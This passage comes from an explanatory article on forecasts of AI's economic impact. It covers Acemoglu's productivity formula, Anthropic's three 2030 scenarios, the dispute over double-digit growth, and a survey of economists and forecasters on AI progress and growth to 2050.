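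The distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than the 4.6 percent figure. AI has since made its greatest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, while even leading models fell short on Epoch AI's own office work. But a hard task can contain a large part that is easy. For example, software that writes up consultations saves physicians time whether or not they trust AI with a diagnosis.

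Aghion and Bunel also compared their answer with historical precedents. If AI has the same effect as electricity had in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it resembles the American computer and internet boom of the late 1990s, growth would rise by 0.8 points. Both figures are higher than the 0.68 points they estimated from the formula. However, the comparison depends on which precedents are chosen, and they chose two technologies that succeeded.

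The economics blog Marginal Revolution points out that the 0.71 percent gain in Acemoglu's first version is the total for ten years, not a yearly gain. It would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, which is ten times as much and close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

### Estimates by banks and institutes

Several institutions have used the formula or a close variant. The table shows how much each expects AI to add to annual growth.

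| Estimate | Percentage points a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.18 in 2030 | TFP, United States |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity, United States and Britain |
| OECD economists, 2026 | up to 0.9 | TFP, United States |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | about 1.5 | Labour productivity |

Labour productivity, or output per worker, rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when production becomes more efficient. As a rule of thumb, economists estimate the labour productivity gain by dividing the TFP gain by the labour share. The TFP range in the OECD's 2024 paper *Miracle or Myth?* corresponds to a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Comparing Goldman Sachs's 1.5, which is a labour productivity figure, with Acemoglu's 0.07, which is a TFP figure, therefore exaggerates the gap between them, though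 it is large on either measure.

Arnon's Penn Wharton model adds a fifth factor to the formula, the speed of adoption. In the model, AI adds almost nothing to annual productivity growth in 2025, and its contribution peaks at 0.2 percentage points in about 2032. The gains total 1.5 percent by 2035. Korinek and colleagues group the model with forecasts of roughly 1.5 percentage points a year, but its 1.5 percent is the total for the whole period.

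*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), the source of the OECD's 2025 estimate, gets higher results for two main reasons. It assumes that 30 to about 60 percent of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads like electricity, computers or mobile phones. It also applies a 30 percent saving to all costs of a task instead of labour costs alone, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. With a labour share of 0.57, this makes the result 1.75 times as large. The assumption is reasonable for office space that another worker can use, but less so for a laptop that sits idle.

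Their method also allows for differences between countries. Finance, software and professional services make up about a quarter of the American economy but only around 15 percent of Italy's or Japan's. For those two countries they expect a gain of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

Other methods do not narrow the range much. In *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, Santaniello and Moroz (2026) of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics expect AI to make the American economy 3.5 percent more productive over ten years. They put published estimates of the long-run gain at anywhere from 1 percent to more than 12 percent. The economist Jonathan Haskel starts from investment in software, data and research rather than from tasks. His central estimate is up to 1 percentage point a year for the United States and 0.3 for Europe, according to a talk summary by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

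### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, making workers better at the tasks they keep, improving work that machines already do, and creating new tasks and products. The formula covers only the first two. New products could matter a great deal, as better products did in PwC's estimate. Arnon notes that his projection omits new products, new tasks and changes in quality, and that AI could also make quality worse.

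The formula also leaves out faster research. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound, because AI that helps produce ideas could raise growth permanently. They add that AI can suggest millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them. Korinek and colleagues include research in their full model and find that it adds little by 2030. They say this result is probably a lower bound too, because research in the model does not improve AI itself.

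But bottlenecks can limit the gains from AI, as they did in Epoch AI's model. The blog *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for court dates. Whole industries can also be bottlenecks. If software becomes cheap and people don't want much more of it, they spend more of their income on things like care and construction, where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, model 65 American industries and warn that this effect could limit total growth. Arnon instead assumes that the industries most exposed to AI will keep growing as a share of the economy, which gives growth a small permanent boost. Which of them is right depends on how much more people buy from these industries when prices fall.

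A lack of competition could also reduce the gains. Aghion and Bunel point out that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, which could keep new firms out.

The formula's most serious omission for an outlook is capability growth. Acemoglu's inputs describe AI as it was in 2023, and he applies them to a ten-year period. Aghion and Bunel allow for falling costs but keep exposure fixed. Korinek and colleagues let all three AI inputs grow, except the saving in their modest scenario, but they choose the 2030 values themselves. The formula can convert a capability forecast into a productivity forecast, but the capability forecast has to come from elsewhere.

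### Using it for 2030 and 2040

The formula is useful for 2030 because its inputs can be tracked. Multiplying exposure by use gives the share of all work that people do with AI. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, this share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by the start of 2030 in their three scenarios. On the growth curves they assume, it would be about 1.9, 2.8 or 4.5 percent by mid-2027. A forecaster could therefore start to rule out scenarios within a year, as long as the surveys and the Claude usage data keep the same definitions. The formula also shows how much would have to change for a large effect. One way to reach a TFP gain of 10 percent by 2030 would be for AI to be able to help with half of all work, for people to use it for 70 percent of that work, and for it to raise productivity by about 60 percent each time.

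The formula limits the productivity gain it can project for 2040. If AI could do every task, every firm used it and labour costs fell to zero, the version used by Acemoglu, and by Aghion and Bunel, would give 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, a gain of 57 percent. Spread over the 14 years from 2026, that is 3.3 percent a year. Additional investment might raise the effect on GDP to between 5 and 6 percentage points a year. Wan and colleagues cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could enable sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. No inputs to the formula could produce growth that high, so a low result is not evidence against the prediction, though it may be wrong for other reasons. Stating the savings as logarithms removes the limit, but the savings would then be far too large for Hulten's theorem to apply.

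The formula also treats AI as a one-time improvement. Growth rises while firms adopt AI, then returns to its old rate. In Arnon's projection, AI's contribution to growth falls to about 0.1 percentage points by the end of the 2030s. The decline follows from assuming that adoption ends and that AI neither creates new products nor speeds up research. Fourteen years is long enough for new products and faster research to matter, and for robots to take on physical tasks that are out of reach in the exposure ratings. Korinek and colleagues end their projections in 2030 largely because their model does not include advances in robotics.

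## Anthropic's three economic scenarios for 2030 and the dispute over double-digit growth

The productivity formula gives no figures for wages or jobs. To estimate those, Korinek and colleagues built a model of the American economy around the formula and ran it month by month to the start of 2030. They published three scenarios in September 2026. The most dramatic one, in which the economy grows by 15 percent a year, led to headlines about a 44-trillion-dollar economy and added to an existing dispute over whether AI could produce growth that fast.

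### How the model works

The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and treats tasks as complements. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5. When one kind of work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it relative to the rest. At that value the equation for total output simplifies to

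1/Y = Σ ωᵢ²/yᵢ,

where Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i and ωᵢ is the task's original share of spending. Take an invented economy with two equally important tasks, designing houses and building them. If AI doubles the supply of designs and nothing else changes, output rises by a third. An unlimited supply of designs would only double output, because somebody still has to build the houses. If all the designers then became equally good builders, output would reach four times its original level.

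The result depends heavily on that 0.5. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and at any value above 1, unlimited designs would mean unlimited output.

The paper divides workers into two groups. The cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects tasks only in these occupations. The other group includes builders, drivers and cooks. This division is crude. The paper's companion website, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, gives electrician and nurse as jobs that displaced coders might move into, but the paper classes registered nurses as cognitive workers.

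Five numbers describe AI in each scenario. Three come from the formula: the share of work AI can affect, the share of that work for which people use it, and the productivity gain from each use. Korinek and colleagues add two more. The first is the share of AI use in which the system works alone instead of helping someone, which is 50 percent in the modest scenario, 75 percent in the substantial one and 90 percent in the extreme one. The second is the number of new human tasks that appear as AI automates old ones. For every four tasks automated, two new ones appear in the modest scenario, one in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme scenario. The modest figure matches an estimate for the United States between 1987 and 2017.

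Automated work needs computers and buildings, which take time to finance and build. In the model, the stock of capital rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what owners can charge for its use. Whether the average worker gains depends on this response, which nobody has measured for AI. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 10 percent above its baseline. If capital responded only a third as strongly, the wage would end up 9 percent below the baseline, because the owners of scarce machines would collect the gains.

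When demand for cognitive workers falls, their wages take a year to make half the adjustment, and firms lay workers off in the meantime. People who lose their jobs can look for work in the other group, but in normal times their search there is only 17 percent as effective as in their own. Korinek and colleagues chose that figure because about one in seven unemployed people who find work switches groups. They lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that switching gets harder when many people try it at once.

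Faster research adds little because new ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Research spending rises with GDP, but by 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6 percent above its baseline. Korinek and colleagues count any self-improvement by AI as part of the productivity gains they assume.

### The three results

The table shows the economy at the start of 2030. The baseline is the same economy without AI.

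| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above baseline | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices, trillions | about $33.5 | $34.1 | $36.3 | $44.4 |
| Growth in the final year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages against baseline | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against baseline | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
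| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest gain amounts to about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because the economy is 32 percent larger but their share of it falls from 60 to 45 percent. The entire gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to its baseline. They add that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

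The growth rates are logarithmic, so 15.4 percent corresponds to 16.6 percent in ordinary terms.

The extreme scenario also requires a capital stock 56 percent above the baseline in 2030. Because the model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of output, the addition comes to roughly $65 trillion, or almost $19 trillion a year from mid-2026, in an economy that produces a little over $30 trillion a year. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts the whole current AI build-out at $2.4 trillion. The real requirement may be smaller, because the model assumes that chips, like all other capital, wear out at 5 percent a year. Chips have to earn back their cost within a few years, so a dollar spent on them has to produce more each year than a dollar spent on an office building. Even if this cut the required investment by three quarters, annual investment would still have to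 rise by more than $4 trillion.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

For the same study, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents judged when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. Thirty-nine percent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent answered "never". Respondents also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer to the last question was about eight months.

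Korinek and colleagues put each respondent's answers into the model rather than asking for a GDP forecast. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent above the baseline and unemployment was 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. On its website, Anthropic gives the GDP figure as 10 percent. The middle half of the GDP results ran from 3 to 19 percent above the baseline. These figures cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030.

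The match with the substantial scenario is weaker than it looks. Respondents estimated the time savings from today's AI, but the model uses their answers for 2030. They also expected less of AI in their own jobs than in general. The median cognitive worker thought AI would be able to do 27 percent of their own work by 2030, while the list of eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using the lower figure in the formula would cut the productivity gain by more than half.

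### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions. Their model has no recessions, financial crises or government response. It also leaves out the further job losses that occur when laid-off workers spend less. The model does not include advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

Anthropic sells the technology that the model describes. The starting values for exposure come from records of how people use Claude, and the researchers used Claude as an assistant. But they publish their assumptions, and the website lets readers change the main ones. Anthropic also had outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Ben Moll, comment on a draft, and it lists objections it has not resolved. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one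 understated effects that are already visible. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

### How the 44 trillion dollars travelled

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* called the scenarios a "prediction" soon after they appeared. More outlets reported the highest figure in October 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, Clark said that in one of Anthropic's models, the American economy grows to $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads through it "in the coming year".

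In the extreme scenario, people in mid-2027 use AI for only about 19 percent of the work it could affect. The result depends on what happens over the next two and a half years, including a large rise in what AI can do. Financial Express pointed out that this result was not a prediction. But it reported that AI would perform almost all knowledge work in the scenario, while the paper puts the share at just under half.

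Other outlets left out more detail. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* said that the model "forecasts" the figure and called a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion nearly double, although it is 47 percent. 1news.az's *Anthropic suggests U.S. economy could grow by nearly 50% by 2030* credited all the growth to AI. Without AI the economy would still reach about $33.5 trillion, so AI's contribution is about $11 trillion. PwC's $15.7 trillion figure lost its qualifications in much the same way. According to these outlets' reports of the speech, Clark mentioned only the highest of the three scenarios.

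### The case for explosive growth

People who argue about "explosive" growth often use different thresholds. Some mean 10 percent a year, at which an economy doubles in about seven years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, meant world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in under three years.

Davidson pointed out that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown steadily for 150 years, but world growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. One explanation is that more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies can build more AI workers whenever it is profitable. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu adds that countries catching up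 with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. But those countries could copy existing technology, while the United States would have to invent most of what it needs.

Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth theory, distinguish two ways in which AI could speed up growth. It could let capital "self-replicate". Normally, extra machines add less and less to output because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output, and growth would be

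g = s × (Y/K) − δ,

where s is the share of output invested, Y/K is the yearly output of each dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With the Anthropic model's values for capital and a quarter of output invested, growth would be 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2 percent, which is no faster than today. If each dollar of AI and robots produced a dollar of output a year, the same investment would give 20 percent. Explosive growth by this route therefore requires machines that are cheap for what they produce, as well as machines that can replace workers.

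AI could also let capital "self-improve" by finding the ideas that make the next AI better. In the Anthropic model, doubling the stock of ideas makes further progress about seven times as hard. To keep growth from slowing, research would have to expand sevenfold with each doubling, which it cannot do if its budget grows only as fast as GDP. Research might expand that fast if each advance also multiplied the number and ability of AI researchers, and if that many could work usefully in parallel. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce the acceleration that Korinek describes with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden in another 2026 paper.

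Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the organization's GATE model can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, a result that surprised the researchers. Growth above 30 percent requires automating closer to 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI automates about 27 percent of the tasks people used to do, and growth reaches 15 percent. The two models therefore give roughly similar growth rates for a given amount of automation, but it is harder to predict when automation will get that far.

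Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth seems plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is not warranted.

### Moll and Imas's answer

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept much of this theory. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they write that a textbook model can produce a growth explosion, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep rising very fast. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

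They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year makes a country twice as rich after 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent, the rate at which the extreme scenario ends, makes it ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They think most people would hesitate to predict increases that large if asked about them directly.

Moll and Imas's own baseline is high. They suggest that growth could stay near 4.7 percent year after year, the rate reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, expects much less and doubts that AI will repeat even the computer boom, when output per hour rose by about 3 percent a year.

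Moll has also bet on a narrower claim. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, US GDP per person, after inflation, rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and one other person, so the bet favours them if the chance is above 20 percent. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If the economy grew by 12 percent every year, Moll would win the bet even though the claim about 10 percent had failed.

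### The premises on which they part

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth. If each had an independent 60 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be only 8 percent. But the assumptions are probably not independent, since AI good enough to automate research quickly would probably automate much else.

**Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.** Much of the disagreement concerns physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that most jobs involve acting in the physical world, and that people who predict explosive growth tend to be vague about how AI will get to that point. They assume that a lack of intelligence holds robotics back more than a lack of real-world experiments. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by contrast,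 extends the trend in METR's time horizons to physical tasks and predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever ones growth requires. The evidence for this is thin because METR's tasks are cognitive. In the Anthropic model, if AI did all cognitive work at no cost but no physical work, productivity would rise to about 2.6 times its starting level and then stop growing, apart from the small effect of new ideas.

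**People keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap.** Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the tasks machines still do badly, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic paper. In a simple example from the Korea Times, if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20 percent of the economy, total output would rise by 20 percent. With the Anthropic model's elasticity, the gain would be only about 13 percent, even if workers moved freely to other industries. Either gain would happen once, not every year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* traces much of the dispute to this point and says the weak-links model is unlikely to persuade optimists because little in it is specific to AI.

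**The extreme scenario requires people to buy the output and firms to invest in producing it.** *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who depend on jobs for income also buy the products. Total wages stay flat in this scenario, so the extra demand would have to come from owners of capital and from investment. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), a blog post from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, adds that most economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for.

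**AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.** The Anthropic model leaves out such disasters, so its results are not evidence for or against this.

**Automated research makes technology improve explosively.** This assumption may matter less than Moll and Imas suggest, at least for a short burst of growth. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research, because a great deal of automation arrives within a few years. One year of growth at that rate would be enough to win the bet. Sustaining it until 2040 would be much harder without better technology, because fewer cognitive tasks would be left to automate.

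The amount of new capital required is the strongest reason to doubt double-digit growth by 2030. There is time to build that capital by 2040, and growth then depends more on robots and automated research.

### Data that could tell the scenarios apart

Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same values in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Putting their growth curves into the model's equations gives these rough values:

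| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, end of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| TFP growth during 2027 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Labour share, end of 2027 | 59.7% | 58.7% | 56% |

GDP growth is a poor guide for now because building data centres adds to GDP before AI has made anyone more productive, and the model excludes that spending.

Productivity is a better measure, but a noisy one. Frey reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's productivity measure, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew by only 0.2 percent over the year. The two figures differ by 1.6 percentage points, as large as the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios for 2027, so a single good year would prove little.

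Business adoption should show a difference sooner, if statisticians measure how much work is done with AI. The Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite instead count the firms that use AI and the firms where workers use generative AI for their own tasks (23 percent in late 2025). The number of firms using AI could double while each still used it for very little.

The labour share usually moves slowly, so a sudden fall is informative. In the substantial scenario it drops by four percentage points in four years, only slightly less than it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario it drops by about that much by the end of 2027. The model's starting value of 60 percent is a conventional figure, not a recent measurement. Measures that count only employees' pay give a lower level, so the change within one series matters more than the level.

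Unemployment among cognitive workers starts at 2.9 percent in the model. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues described AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted so far despite rapid growth in its use, and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. Clark acknowledged in Bangkok that AI was already leading to job cuts in some areas, according to 1news.az. These observations fit both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one.

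Low unemployment in later years would not rule out the extreme scenario either. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers in 2030 was only 2.6 percent, but their wages were 42 percent below the baseline. When they made wages very rigid, cognitive wages ended slightly above the baseline and unemployment reached 24 percent. Forecasters therefore need to track pay in the exposed occupations as well as unemployment, or they could miss a fall in wages like the one in the first case.

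## A survey that separates AI progress from its economic effects

Anthropic's three scenarios come without probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how likely each one is supposed to be. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and then what would happen to the American economy in each case. The answers show what respondents expect and whether they disagree because they forecast different AI progress or different economic effects from the same progress.

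### How the survey worked

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts received $100 an hour. Prizes went to the best written explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

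The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much it is used. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Because progress may be uneven, respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would say best matches overall progress at the end of 2030.

Each respondent also gave an overall forecast, which should be an average of the forecasts for the separate scenarios, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Someone who expects growth of 2, 2.5 and 3 percent in the three scenarios can't consistently expect 4 percent overall. Karger and colleagues checked for such contradictions and invited respondents to correct them. They removed some but not all of the forecasts that remained inconsistent.

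The economists who took part were more junior and more often European than the full group invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to the under-represented groups. This lowered the growth forecasts somewhat and moved the forecasts of labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) further from today's level.

For the main outcomes, respondents gave a central estimate and a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The published figures are the separate medians of the central estimates, the lower ends and the upper ends. The published range therefore shows how unsure a typical respondent was, but it does not show unusual views.

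### What the respondents expect

The table gives average probabilities and median forecasts, with the ranges for growth under rapid progress in brackets.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
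| Growth per year 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if rapid | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
| Growth per year 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if rapid | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

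Economists put 61.4 percent on moderate or rapid progress, yet their growth forecast of 2.5 percent barely exceeds the recent rate of 2.4. The two answers fit together, because economists expect little extra growth from better AI. Their median forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 under moderate and 3.3 under rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent.

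Even the forecasts for rapid AI progress have precedents. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the study, the United States last grew by more than 3.5 percent a year over a decade between 1992 and 2001. Labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s. Under rapid progress, economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth by 2050, up from 71 percent in 2023. Their share was last that high in 1939. Moll and Imas suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth, which is higher than the median economist's forecast even for the rapid scenario.

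A minority of respondents gave forecasts far from the medians. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more for 2045 to 2049 if progress is rapid.

Under rapid progress, economists expect unemployment of 6 percent in 2030, about half the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario. They expect people to leave the labour force instead, and the labour share to fall from about 55 percent to 52 percent in 2030 and 45 percent in 2050. They expect the economy to be about 2.3 times its 2025 size by 2050, but median household income, after inflation, to be only 24 percent above its 2023 level.

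The economists also disagree with Anthropic's model about which workers are at risk. The model applies AI only to cognitive occupations, but under rapid progress the economists expect white-collar jobs to stay at about 20 percent of the labour force while skilled trades and industrial jobs fall from 13 percent to 8 percent by 2050. Superforecasters and AI experts expect white-collar jobs to shrink to 16 and 18 percent, respectively. The economists' predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to a standard measure of each occupation's exposure to language models. They may have been thinking of robots, which that measure doesn't cover, or extrapolating from the long decline of factory work.

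### From 2030 and 2050 to 2040

The survey has no questions about 2040. To draw a path between the two dates, Karger and colleagues assume that the growth rate moves in a straight line from the first forecast to the second. With GDP in 2025 set to 100, the overall forecast for 2040 is simple, because growth stays at 2.5 percent:

100 × 1.025¹⁵ = 145.

Under rapid progress, growth is 3.3 percent for five years and then rises slowly towards 3.5, averaging 3.37 percent over the following ten years:

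100 × 1.033⁵ × 1.0337¹⁰ = 164.

Extending the same calculation to 2050 makes the rapid economy 25 percent larger than the other, which matches the paper's totals of $54.7 trillion and $43.7 trillion.

The same method works for other forecasts. Karger and colleagues found nine projections for 2025 to 2029 from official bodies and private forecasters. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8 percent, is above the economists' forecast. For 2045 to 2049 they found two projections, 1.3 percent from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and 1.6 percent from the OECD.

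| Path | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 | GDP in 2040 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical official projection | 2.0% | 1.3–1.6% | 131–133 |
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 145 (114–187) |
| Economists, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.5% | 164 (119–235) |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 3.7% | 5.3% | 182 |

The brackets apply the low or the high growth rate in every year. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the brackets are too wide to be 80 percent ranges, but they show how much the economists' two cases overlap.

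The economists' ordinary forecast therefore already includes some effect from AI. It puts the economy of 2040 about 10 percent above the official path, in which growth slows as the population ages. Adding an AI effect to their figure of 145 would count part of that effect twice.

The choice of baseline matters even more for jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI in the rapid scenario. They compare participation of 55.0 percent in that scenario with the 59.2 percent that economists expect under slow progress. In an adult population of 270 million, the 4.2-point gap is 11 million people, which they round down. The CBO expects participation of 62.1 percent in the late 2040s. Against that baseline, the gap is 7.1 points, or 19 million people.

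### Splitting the disagreement in two

Two economists can disagree about growth because they expect different amounts of AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different economic effects. An example with numbers close to the survey's quartiles shows how to tell these two reasons apart.

Suppose both economists expect growth of 3.4 percent with rapid AI progress and 2.4 percent without it, but one gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.47 and 2.60 percent, a gap of 0.13 percentage points. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but one expects growth of 2.9 percent with it and 2.2 percent without it, while the other expects 4.5 and 3.0 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.3 and 3.2 percent, a gap of about 0.9 points. Typical disagreements about growth in each scenario therefore affect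 the overall forecast much more here than typical disagreements about the chance of rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues make this comparison for all respondents at once. They fit a probability curve to each person's answers, pool the curves and divide the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. Respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, so the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. These are the results for economists:

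| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

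Most of the spread comes from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement among them. Nearly all of their disagreement about growth in 2030 is about the economy, not AI progress.

A thread announcing the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), attributes 5.2 percent of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. But in the paper, almost all of that share comes from each respondent's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and disagreement accounts for only 0.3 percent.

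The last row is so small partly because the economists expect so little from rapid progress. Disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes

(spread of the probabilities)² × (extra growth from rapid progress)².

The published shares imply that the economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a spread of about 8 percentage points, and that they expect such progress to add about one point to growth. If they expected it to add ten points, the same spread of probabilities would contribute a hundred times as much to the variance, more than their disagreement about the economy does now. The paper's teaching example illustrates this with two invented forecasters, who expect rapid progress to add 6 and 3.6 points to growth. Their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11 percent of the variance, compared with 3 percent for their disagreement about the economy.

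Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so separating them would account for only roughly 1 percent more of the variance, which is too little to change the finding.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

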